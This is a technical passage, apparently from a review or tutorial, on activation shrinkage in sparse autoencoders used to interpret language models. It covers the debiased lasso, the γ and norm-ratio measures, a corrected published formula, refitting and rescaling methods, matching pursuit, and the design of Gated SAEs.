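The debiased lasso leaves the penalty alone and corrects the estimate afterwards, using the dot products of size λ/2 that the leftover error still has with the active predictors:

$$\boldsymbol{\beta}^{\text{debiased}} = \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\text{lasso}} + M X^\top\big(\mathbf{y} - X\boldsymbol{\beta}^{\text{lasso}}\big)$$

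The matrix $M$ stands in for the inverse of $X^\top X$, which doesn't exist when there are more predictors than observations. In *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, Javanmard and Montanari (2013) compute $M$ one row at a time, minimising the variance of each corrected coefficient while keeping its remaining bias below a limit.

The correction applies to every coefficient, including those the lasso set to zero. In the table's example, $M$ is the identity matrix and the debiased coefficients are the least-squares values, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5 and 8. The result is no longer sparse. Statisticians accept this because they use the method mainly for confidence intervals and significance tests, which the lasso's own coefficients do not provide.

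Javanmard and Montanari's guarantee requires the number of nonzero coefficients to be small compared with $\sqrt{n}/\log p$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $p$ the number of predictors. This quantity is about 1.9 for the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, where the 512 neurons correspond to observations and the 131,072 latents to predictors. An SAE with dozens of active latents is far outside the range the theorem covers.

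### The oracle property

Fan and Li compared their method with an imaginary oracle that knows in advance which coefficients are zero. In Zou's formulation, a method has the oracle property if two things hold as the amount of data grows without limit:

- The probability that it selects exactly the right predictors approaches 1.
- Its estimates of the nonzero coefficients have the same limiting distribution as least squares on the right predictors.

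The lasso lacks this property because a single λ controls both selection and shrinkage. The noise in each estimated coefficient falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the lasso, with predictors on a fixed scale, shrinks coefficients by an amount proportional to $\lambda/n$. λ must therefore grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ to screen out noise reliably, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ for the bias to become negligible relative to that noise. Zou also proved that with some patterns of correlation between predictors, no choice of λ makes the lasso's selection reliable.

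The adaptive lasso avoids the conflict because, as the sample size n grows, its weights for irrelevant predictors grow without limit, while those for relevant predictors converge to finite values. Zou proved the oracle property for a fixed number of linearly independent predictors and independent noise. With q = 1, λ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. For SCAD, the threshold τ, measured on the scale of the coefficients, must fall to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Fan and Li proved that a local minimum with the oracle property then exists, but not that an algorithm will find it.

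The property guarantees little about weak coefficients when data are limited. Zhang's results for MCP cover cases with more predictors than observations, but they require every nonzero coefficient to be larger than the point where the penalty becomes flat. That point must rise with the noise and the number of candidate predictors.

### When the dictionary is learned too

The oracle property has no direct counterpart for a single activation vector, because it describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. Here the observations are the vector's entries, and the language model fixes their number. The variance argument for shrinkage is also weaker. Statisticians judge a regression by how well it predicts new data, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct the vector it receives, and least squares on a given set of latents does that with the smallest squared error. Shrinkage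 could still improve the estimate of a feature's true strength if interference from other features acts like noise.

A larger difference is that the lasso's predictors are fixed data, while an SAE's decoder directions adapt to the penalty during training. Refitting the activations afterwards does not undo the penalty's effect on those directions.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training has tilted each learned direction 10 degrees towards the other feature's, to about (0.985, 0.174) and (0.174, 0.985). If an input contains only the first feature, at strength 2, refitting its latent gives an activation of 1.97 and leaves an error of length 0.35. If an input contains both features at strength 2, refitting both latents reduces the reconstruction error to zero, but the activations are about 1.73, which is still 14% too low, so the error can't be used to detect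 the remaining shrinkage.

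## Measuring shrinkage from the size of the reconstruction

Shrinkage makes activations too small. The formulas above compare them with the true strength of each feature, which nobody can look up in a language model. Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic put "true" in quotation marks when they defined shrinkage.

Artificial settings solve only part of the problem. *SynthSAEBench* generates activation vectors from 16,384 features with known directions and strengths, but its standard metrics measure the decoder directions and whether latents fire on the right inputs, not how strongly they fire. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that predict moves in chess and Othello. Researchers can check whether a latent in these SAEs corresponds to a fact about the board, such as a knight on f3,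 but such facts are either true or false, so they provide no strength to compare with the latent's activation.

Researchers therefore compare activations with the values that would best reconstruct the input. They can do this for each latent separately, by refitting the activations, or for the whole reconstruction at once. The second approach needs only the input $\mathbf{x}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

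### The norm ratio

The simplest measure, which Wright and Sharkey used on Pythia-70M, compares the length of the reconstruction with the length of the input. One version is

$$\text{norm ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset. If a single latent has an activation of 0.5 for a feature of strength 1, and nothing else is in the input, the ratio is 0.5, as it should be.

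The ratio is misleading when the SAE misses part of the input for other reasons. Suppose a reconstruction already has the best possible scale, so that neither stretching nor shrinking it would reduce the error. The error must then be perpendicular to the reconstruction, and by Pythagoras's theorem

$$\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$$

An unbiased but imperfect reconstruction is always shorter than its input. If it misses 20% of the input's squared length, the norm ratio is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, which looks like 11% shrinkage even though there is none.

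This flaw also distorts comparisons between SAEs. A larger penalty coefficient usually increases the error, so the norm ratio would tend to fall even if the remaining activations were unbiased.

### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead measured how much the reconstructions should be rescaled to fit the inputs best. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number that minimises

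$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}{\gamma} - \mathbf{x}\right\|^2$$

If γ is 0.8, dividing the reconstructions by 0.8 gives the best fit and makes them 25% longer. A value of 1 means no overall rescaling would help, and a value above 1 means the reconstructions are too long.

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown. Writing $s$ for $1/\gamma$ and expanding the square gives

$$s^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 - 2s\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}] + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$$

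The derivative with respect to $s$ is zero when $s\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]$, so

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}$$

Training code doesn't usually record the dot product of the reconstruction and the input. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specific domains, shows how to replace it with the mean squared error:

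$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2}$$

The table shows both measures for an input of length 1 whose best reconstruction misses 20% of the squared length. The middle column shows that reconstruction multiplied by 0.9, and the last column shows it scaled up to the input's length.

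| | Best scale | Scaled by 0.9 | Stretched to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of reconstruction | 0.8 | 0.648 | 1 |
| Dot product with input | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.894 |
| Squared error | 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.211 |
| Norm ratio | 0.894 | 0.805 | 1 |
| γ | 1 | 0.9 | 1.118 |

γ recovers the scaling exactly. Stretching the reconstruction to the length of the input, which would be the natural repair for a low norm ratio, makes the error worse. The two measures are related by

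$$\text{norm ratio} = \gamma \times \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the reconstruction and the input. (For a dataset, the cosine is $\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]$ divided by the square root of $\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$.) The norm ratio mixes errors of scale with errors of direction, and γ keeps only the errors of scale. *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes γ as measuring how much the decoder underestimates the length of the input, but the first column shows a decoder that underestimates it by 11% with γ equal to 1.

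A 10% error in scale raises the squared error by only 0.008, or 4% of its original value. Total error is therefore a poor way to detect a moderate, uniform bias.

### An error in the first published formula

In the version of their paper that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in April 2024, the formula for computing γ was

$$\gamma_{\text{old}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2}}$$

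Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found the mistake and raised it when Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Marks tried the formula on a one-dimensional case with an input of 1 and a reconstruction of 1/2. The answer should be 1/2, but the formula gives $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

Marks's first proposed replacement was, in effect, $\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]/\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, the factor that scales the input to best match the reconstruction. It is correct in one dimension but fails for imperfect reconstructions. In the first column of the table it equals 0.8, even further from 1 than the norm ratio. Marks then noticed that the best factor for scaling the input is not the reciprocal of the best factor for scaling the reconstruction. For example, both factors are close to zero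 when the input and reconstruction are almost perpendicular.

This made Marks doubt whether the usual measures capture a real effect. When two vectors of equal length point in different directions, shrinking either one slightly brings it closer to the other. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that this was the main reason for using γ instead of the norm ratio. An imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than its input, and γ measures only the shortening beyond that. Shah expected even Gated SAEs, which largely avoid shrinkage, to have norm ratios below 1.

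Senthooran Rajamanoharan traced the mistake to the derivation, which used the error left after the best rescaling instead of the SAE's actual error. The team corrected the definition and formula and redrew the graph for GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. The correction did not change the comparison between L1-trained and Gated SAEs.

Algebra shows why. Substituting the correct γ into the old formula gives

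$$\gamma_{\text{old}} = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}}$$

The mistake made shrinkage look slightly milder. A true value of 0.9 came out as 0.905, and 0.8 came out as 0.816. But it could not have changed which of two SAEs appeared more shrunken, because for correct values below 2, the old value always rises with the correct one, and the two are equal at 1.

### Values for L1-trained and Gated SAEs

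Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for L1-trained SAEs on the neuron activations of GELU-1L, and that it fell further as the L1 coefficient rose. γ stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is.

The revised paper also lists γ for 54 SAEs of each kind on Pythia-2.8B, which is larger than the Pythia models discussed earlier. The SAEs cover the attention output, the output of the MLP (a block of neurons) and the residual stream in each of five layers.

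| Where the SAE was trained | γ, L1-trained | γ, Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.554–0.930 | 0.985–1.007 |
| MLP output | 0.883–0.986 | 0.993–1.012 |
| Residual stream | 0.916–1.021 | 0.991–1.008 |

All but two of the L1-trained SAEs had γ below 1. The lowest value, 0.554, came from an SAE with an average of 0.3 active latents, which damaged the language model's predictions slightly more than replacing the attention output with zeros. The next lowest was 0.747. Differences in sparsity do not explain the gap between L1-trained and Gated SAEs. On the attention output of layer 4, an L1-trained SAE with 24.2 active latents had a γ of 0.848, while a Gated SAE with 24.7 had a γ of 1.007.

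The series of SAEs that most clearly shows the effect of the L1 coefficient was trained on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Each SAE reconstructs the attention output of layer 20 and has 196,608 latents.

| λ (in units of 0.00001) | L0 | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329.7 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 0.841 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 0.786 |
| 7 | 15.9 | 0.755 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 0.715 |

The coefficients are small because the team divided the squared error by the number of dimensions and by the average length of the input. Gated SAEs at the same place in the model had γ between 0.991 and 1.038.

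The one-latent formula predicts that γ falls as λ rises. If a feature has strength $g$ and its latent loses λ/2, then γ is $1-\lambda/(2g)$. But a larger λ also switches off the weakest, most shrunken latents. This partly offsets the fall, so γ need not decrease steadily. On the MLP output of layer 16 in Pythia-2.8B, γ was 0.919 at λ = 0.000025, 0.947 at 0.00003 and 0.914 at 0.000035.

Some results for Gemma-7B don't fit the pattern. L1-trained SAEs on its residual stream had γ values as high as 2.179, meaning their reconstructions were far too long, which the L1 penalty cannot explain. All five L1-trained SAEs with γ above 1.2 had fewer than 14% of their latents still in use, a sign that training had gone badly. But a Gated SAE with 85% of its latents in use had a γ of 2.56. Because γ averages squared lengths, a few very long activation vectors can dominate it, which may have happened here.

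Karvonen and colleagues also found much more shrinkage in L1-trained SAEs than in Gated ones on their chess and Othello models. Their training loss used the length of the error instead of its square, so the λ/2 cut doesn't apply. We can still use γ to compare such SAEs with others, because its definition doesn't involve the training loss.

### What a single number can hide

γ describes the scale of all the reconstructions together, so activations that are too high can cancel out others that are too low. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions, their features have strengths of 10 and 6, and the SAE gives both an activation of 8. One activation is 20% too low and the other is a third too high. The squared length of the reconstruction and its dot product with the input are both 128, so γ is exactly 1.

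The L1 penalty can itself cause partial cancellation. In the earlier example with three overlapping latents, γ is 0.76, although the two latents whose features are present keep only 64% of their true strength.

Strong latents also affect γ more than weak ones. When the decoder directions are perpendicular and the decoder bias is zero, γ is a weighted average of the fraction of its true strength that each latent keeps, and each weight is the latent's activation times its true strength. In the example that began with activations of 5, 10 and 3, the penalty lowered each by 0.5, leaving 90%, 95% and 83% of their true strengths. γ is 0.934, close to the fraction for the strongest latent. Dividing all three activations by 0.934 gives about 4.8, 10.2 and 2.7, so the strongest latent ends up too high and the other two remain too low.

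The decoder bias can hide shrinkage too. Suppose every input is the sum of the same constant vector, with squared length 9, and a perpendicular part from features, with squared length 1. If the decoder bias reproduces the constant exactly and the latents reconstruct the rest at half strength, γ is 9.25/9.5, or 0.97. Subtracting the bias from both the input and the reconstruction before computing γ gives the correct value, 0.5. In an extreme case, two L1-trained SAEs for Gemma-7B had so few active latents that their average L0 rounded to 0.0. Their reconstructions were little more than the decoder bias, yet their γ values were 1.009 and 1.007.

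In the earlier example with tilted decoder directions, some shrinkage remained after refitting. Neither measure detects it, because the reconstruction is perfect and so γ and the norm ratio are both 1.

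## Rescaling and refitting a trained autoencoder

Researchers have tried to undo shrinkage without training a new SAE. The corrections they have tested change different parts of the trained SAE.

| Correction | Which latents fire | Activations | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factors | Unchanged | One multiplier per latent | Unchanged |
| Rescale and shift | Unchanged | One multiplier and one constant per latent | Unchanged |
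| Decoder fine-tuning | Unchanged | One multiplier per latent | Retrained |
| Refinement | Unchanged, though some may drop out | Solved again for each input | Unchanged |
| Inference-time optimisation | Chosen again for each input | Solved again for each input | Unchanged |

### One multiplier per latent

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, four times the dimension of the residual stream. They trained each one on six passes through 100 million tokens of web text. Roughly 13 to 80 latents fired per token. In every layer but the last, the reconstruction's norm was on average less than 90% of the input's, though these ratios overstate the shrinkage.

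To correct the activations, they put a multiplier $s_i$ for each latent between the encoder and the decoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They then trained again on the same text without the L1 penalty and compared several choices of which parameters to train. The Scale variant trained only the multipliers. The Decoder variant also trained the decoder, so its directions could rotate. The Unrotated Decoder variant kept the directions fixed, which left little to train besides the multipliers and the decoder bias. Other variants trained the encoder. As a control, they gave the original SAE the same amount of extra training with the L1 penalty.

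Every variant that trained the encoder made far more latents fire, because training no longer included the L1 penalty, the only term in the loss that had discouraged firing. With λ = 1, for example, the latent for a feature of strength 0.4 stays off. Without the penalty, turning it on lowers the loss, as does turning on any other latent that explains a little of the remaining error. Wright and Sharkey therefore set these variants aside. Positive multipliers leave every zero at zero, so the same latents fire on the same tokens. For this reason, they expected the multipliers to leave interpretability unaffected.

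The other variants brought the norm ratios much closer to 1, though five of the six layers still had a gap. Wright and Sharkey attributed the remaining gap to features that the encoder misses and to other errors that the decoder cannot correct.

| Variant | Squared error removed | Rise in perplexity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 6% | 16% |
| Decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Both columns show the share of the original SAE's damage that the correction removed, so 100% would mean a perfect reconstruction or an undisturbed language model. In the case from Cunningham and colleagues where perplexity rose from 25 to 40, removing 24% of the rise would bring it down to about 36. The correction left most of the damage in place, but it improved the model's predictions more than the change in squared error would suggest.

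Refitting also took little compute, with most variants converging within 20 to 30 million tokens. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can apply the scaling factor $s_i$ to latent $i$'s encoder weights and bias without slowing the SAE.

The L1 penalty subtracts a constant from activations, so a multiplier corrects the shrinkage imperfectly. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature has strength 1 on half of the inputs that contain it and strength 5 on the other half. Its latent has activations of 0.5 and 4.5. The multiplier with the smallest squared error is 1.12, which turns them into 0.56 and 5.05. The strong activation is now about right, but the weak one is still 44% too low. Multipliers therefore work best for latents whose features have similar strength whenever they occur.

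### Why frequent latents needed larger multipliers

The one-latent formula predicts that latents for weak features need larger multipliers, and that frequency makes no difference. It also predicts that the absolute correction, the average amount by which fine-tuning raises an activation, is the same for strong and weak features. Wright and Sharkey checked these predictions on layer 5 latents, excluding those that almost never fired. The table shows correlations with the logarithms of activation strength and frequency. The rows marked "partial" hold the other variable constant.

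| Quantity | Activation strength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | −0.710 | 0.786 |
| Multiplier, partial | −0.501 | 0.652 |
| Absolute correction | −0.078 | 0.569 |
| Absolute correction, partial | 0.378 | 0.646 |

The predictions about strength held up fairly well. Weaker latents got larger multipliers, and the absolute correction was almost unrelated to strength until frequency was held constant. The prediction about frequency failed in every row. Wright and Sharkey concluded that the penalty mainly suppresses weak, frequent features. In the Decoder variant, the directions of weak, frequent latents also rotated the most.

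Wright and Sharkey proposed that frequency could matter through regression dilution, which lowers the activations of rare latents more. This seems at first to predict an effect in the wrong direction, since rare latents would need larger multipliers if multipliers could correct the dilution. Wright and Sharkey argued that they cannot, because the noise arises in the encoder, so they still expected no relationship between a latent's multiplier and its frequency.

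But fitting a multiplier is itself a regression on noisy measurements, so the result depends on how often the feature occurs as well as on how much its activations have shrunk. Suppose a feature has strength 2, and its latent has an activation of 1.5 when the feature is present and a mistaken activation of 0.5 on 1% of all inputs. A multiplier of 1.33 would restore the correct activations to 2. If the feature occurs on 10% of inputs, the multiplier with the smallest squared error is 1.32. If it occurs on 0.1% of inputs, the best multiplier is 0.63, because mistaken activations are then ten times as common as correct ones, and a larger multiplier would enlarge both.

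The correlation with frequency may also come from too little training. Multipliers for rare latents get few updates, so some may have stayed near their starting values. Wright and Sharkey advised longer training for anyone studying very rare latents, but tested neither explanation. Until someone does, the correlation is weak evidence that the L1 penalty shrinks frequent features more, because multipliers may be a poor measure of shrinkage in rare ones.

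### Refinement

Refinement solves for the activations again on every input, much as statisticians refit a regression on the predictors they selected with the lasso. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the input minus the decoder bias, and let $D_S$ contain the decoder directions of the latents that fired.

1. Run the encoder and record which latents are active.
2. Freeze that set and the decoder.
3. Starting from the encoder's activations $\mathbf{u}$, change them in the direction that lowers the squared error, and set any that become negative to zero.
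4. Repeat until the error stops falling.

With a step size of η, one round of step 3 is

$$\mathbf{u} \leftarrow \max\!\big(\mathbf{u} + \eta\, D_S^\top(\mathbf{y} - D_S\mathbf{u}),\; 0\big)$$

In the earlier example, the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the true strengths are 2 and 1, and λ = 1. The penalty lowers the activations to 1.6875 and 0.6875, and leaves an error whose dot product with each direction is 0.5, which is λ/2. With η = 0.5, one step raises the activations to 1.9375 and 0.9375 and reduces the dot products to 0.1. A second step raises them to 1.9875 and 0.9875. The activations approach 2 and 1, where the error is zero.

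This method is called projected gradient descent. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) instead uses a standard solver for non-negative least squares, then checks numerically that the result is optimal. At the optimum, the leftover error has a dot product of zero with the direction of every latent that is still active, and raising any activation that has fallen to zero does not lower the error.

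The average change in activations after refinement shows whether the encoder's errors lean in one direction. Refinement would also help an encoder that is too low on some inputs and too high on others, but the average activation would barely change. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied this test to ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty and to TopK autoencoders. Refinement raised activations on average in the ReLU autoencoders but not in the TopK ones, where the changes were also smaller. It noticeably improved the squared error and the language model's predictions for both kinds, but the ReLU autoencoders closed only part of their gap with the TopK ones.

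*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the test in a toy model with known features. The model compressed 32 features, each present on 5% of inputs, into eight dimensions, and represented only the 22 most important. The SAEs had 128 latents, and the comparison used one SAE of each kind, with about four latents active per input.

| SAE | L0 | Average change in active latents | Squared error removed |
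|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The contrast in the third column is strong evidence that the L1 penalty, rather than something common to all SAEs, lowered the activations. The last column is weaker evidence about shrinkage than it looks, because refinement removed almost two thirds of the TopK SAE's error even though that SAE had no bias to correct. A good deal of the 91.2% probably also came from fixing errors in both directions.

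### What the percentages are shares of

"91%" in the toy model and "part of the gap" in the OpenAI paper sound contradictory, but they have different denominators.

| Study | Correction | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Sharkey | Scale factors | 6% | The SAE's own squared error |
| Wright and Sharkey | Decoder fine-tuning | 8.8% | The SAE's own squared error |
| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* | Refinement | 91.2% | The SAE's own squared error |
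| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Refinement | "Part" | The gap between ReLU and TopK |

The 91.2% cannot be a share of the gap between the two kinds of SAE, because the paper reports the same quantity for the TopK SAE. The average squared errors across three training runs allow a rough estimate of how much of that gap refinement closes. They were 0.0143 for L1 SAEs with this penalty and 0.0106 for TopK SAEs with four active latents. If the percentages apply to those averages, refinement would leave errors of about 0.0013 for the L1 SAE and 0.0037 for the TopK SAE. It would then have closed the whole gap and left the L1 SAE with the lower error, which is not what OpenAI found on language models.

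Refinement is unusually powerful in the toy model. An average input contains only about one of the 22 represented features, and the L1 SAE has about four latents with which to reconstruct it in an eight-dimensional space, so almost any reasonable set of directions can give a low error. The L1 SAE can also use more latents on complicated inputs, whereas the TopK SAE can use at most four. The L1 SAEs reached a low error even though they learned accurate directions for an average of 77% of the represented features, compared with 100% for the TopK SAEs.

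Wright and Sharkey's 8.8% has the same denominator as the 91.2% but is about a tenth the size. Their multipliers are the same for every input, so they can correct only errors that recur, and Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream contains far more than the latents capture. The 91.2% is a good demonstration that shrinkage exists, but it gives little indication of how much of a real SAE's error a refit would remove.

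### Removing shrinkage without closing the gap

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked how much of the advantage of Gated SAEs comes from the absence of shrinkage. They trained ordinary L1 SAEs on GELU-1L and froze them. For each latent they then learned a multiplier $\alpha_i$ and a constant $\beta_i$. If $z_i$ is the latent's value before the ReLU, its new activation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_i z_i + \beta_i) \quad \text{if } z_i > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

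The old encoder still determines when the latent fires, and the two new parameters change only the strength of its activation. The constant makes this correction better suited to the L1 penalty than a multiplier alone. In the one-latent case, $\alpha_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = \lambda/2$ restore every surviving activation exactly, including the weak one that a multiplier left 44% too low. When latents overlap, the shrinkage is no longer exactly $\lambda/2$, but training can find the best constant for each latent.

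The corrected SAEs no longer showed shrinkage by the γ measure. But they improved only a little in loss recovered at a given L0, and most of the gap to Gated SAEs of the same size remained. An L1 SAE with these extra parameters has exactly the same architecture as a Gated SAE, so the two differ only in how they were trained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated SAEs do better mainly because they learn better encoder and decoder directions.

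This agrees with what OpenAI found for TopK, although OpenAI let each activation vary freely on each input and Rajamanoharan and colleagues allowed only two adjustable numbers per latent. Both tests suggest that an L1 SAE's performance suffers more from other faults than from activations that are too low. The L1 penalty may still have caused those other faults, since it was part of the loss while the SAE learned its directions and which latents to activate.

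### Replacing the encoder

Refinement accepts the encoder's choice of latents. Inference-time optimisation discards the encoder altogether, and treats the decoder as a fixed dictionary from which a search algorithm picks latents for each input. Finding the best combination exactly is NP-hard, so researchers use greedy methods. Orthogonal matching pursuit works like this:

1. Start with no active latents, so that the leftover error is the whole input minus the decoder bias.
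2. Add the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the leftover error.
3. Solve least squares for the activations of all latents chosen so far.
4. Recompute the leftover error and return to step 2, until the chosen number of latents is active.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gradient pursuit, which replaces the exact solution in step 3 with a single gradient step and so runs faster on the chips used for neural networks. They also required activations to be non-negative, as in an SAE. The resulting activations have no L1 shrinkage, because no step involves a penalty.

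The method lets researchers compare dictionaries independently of their encoders. At most target levels of L0, dictionaries from Gated SAEs had a small but consistent advantage over those from L1 SAEs, though the difference between the best dictionary of each kind was marginal. The best L1 dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents, and the best Gated one from an SAE with about 20. So an L1 SAE trained with a weak penalty can have a dictionary nearly as good as a Gated SAE's, although its encoder uses far too many latents.

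L1 and Gated SAEs differed more in their encoders than in their dictionaries. For L1 SAEs, gradient pursuit did much better than the original encoder, and learning a multiplier and constant for each latent did not close the gap. The gap was smaller for Gated SAEs. Gradient pursuit also did better than letting the encoder choose the latents and then optimising only their strengths. The L1 encoder's choice of latents was therefore part of the problem, along with the strengths it gave them.

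One can get some of this benefit from a much simpler change to the encoder, by training with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only the largest activations, or only those above a cutoff. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that this is sometimes more efficient than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. The weaker penalty also shrinks the activations less.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used orthogonal matching pursuit on larger models, with decoders designed to need little storage. In the most compressed version, which learned 293 times fewer values than a full SAE, replacing the trained encoder with matching pursuit raised the loss-recovered score, where 1 is perfect, by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. This closed most of the gap with versions that had larger decoders. On one graphics processor, matching pursuit handled about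 13,000 tokens per second, compared with about 1.8 million for the trained encoder, so the paper recommends it only for offline analysis.

Bricken and colleagues worried that strong algorithms might choose latents that improve reconstruction but not interpretability. When members of Rajamanoharan's team inspected a few latents by hand, they saw no obvious difference in interpretability between the encoder's activations and the optimiser's. The two sets of activations agreed closely where a latent was strongly active but hardly at all where it was weakly active.

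Later evidence is mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind. In one, on Pythia-160M, optimising the activations made latents more selective for the concepts tested and generally made interventions on those latents work better. In another, on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs that used matching pursuit in both training and inference reconstructed better than ordinary ones but did worse at predicting concepts from a few latents.

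### What remains after a refit

Refitting can restore the strength of a latent that fired, if the SAE has the right direction for the feature, but it cannot restore a latent that the penalty set to zero. Suppose an input contains two features with perpendicular directions and strengths of 5 and 0.4. With λ = 1, their activations are 4.5 and 0, and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Refitting raises the first activation to 5, which removes the 0.25. The 0.16 remains because the second latent is not in the support. Inference-time optimisation could bring that latent back, but it would have to raise L0 or drop another latent.

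None of the methods that freeze the decoder can repair directions that the penalty distorted. O'Neill and colleagues compared two situations in synthetic data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, in eight dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary, optimising the activations gave the highest correlation with the true ones, ahead of every trained encoder. When each method had to use a dictionary learned by an SAE, the optimiser did about as well as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which optimises the activations during training too, scored over 10% higher than both. (Their optimiser kept an L1 penalty, so its activations were themselves shrunken, which correlations hardly register.)

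*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found the same limit in other controlled experiments. It kept the dictionaries of several kinds of SAE but replaced their encoders with FISTA, an iterative algorithm for the lasso. With or without the SAE's own activations as a starting point, this did not come close to a method that used FISTA to learn its dictionary from scratch. The paper concludes that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck.

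*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* attributes most of the problem to the encoder instead. The two papers measured different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* measured how well the language model performs on the reconstructions, and a stronger search can improve the reconstructions even when the directions are imperfect. The synthetic experiments measured whether the latents match the true features. In the earlier example with directions tilted by 10 degrees, refitting gave a perfect reconstruction even though both activations were still 14% too low.

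Refitting an existing SAE is worthwhile for researchers who want only better reconstructions, and fitting multipliers takes very little compute. Accurate activation strengths also require accurate decoder directions, which means changing the training. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) refits the activations during training. For each input, it uses FISTA with an L1 penalty to select the active latents, then solves for their activations again without the penalty. It updates the decoder using the refitted values, not the shrunken ones, though the penalty still determines which latents fire.

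## Gated autoencoders: separate estimates of presence and strength

An L1 SAE's encoder produces one number for each latent. The latent is active if this number is positive, and the number's size determines how much of the decoder direction goes into the reconstruction. Only the choice of active latents needs a sparsity penalty, because without one a latent would fire whenever it explained a little of the remaining error. Once a latent is active, penalizing its size makes the reconstruction worse without lowering L0.

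Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into two paths and applied the L1 penalty only to the path that determines which latents are active. They called the design a Gated SAE, after gated linear units, which are neural network layers in which one set of outputs multiplies another. Unlike rescaling or refitting, it prevents shrinkage while the SAE is learning its directions.

### The gate path and the magnitude path

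The gate path computes a gate value for each latent, and the latent is active if that value is positive:

$$\pi_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}}$$

The magnitude path estimates how strong the latent should be if it is active:

$$m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The latent's activation is $m_i$ if $\pi_i > 0$, and zero otherwise. The decoder is the same as in an L1 SAE.

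Both paths use the same encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, so they project the input onto the same direction. Each path has its own bias, and the magnitude path also multiplies the projection by $\exp(r_i)$, a learned scale factor that the exponential keeps positive. Sharing the weights adds only two numbers per latent, while separate encoder weights would give the SAE about 50% more parameters.

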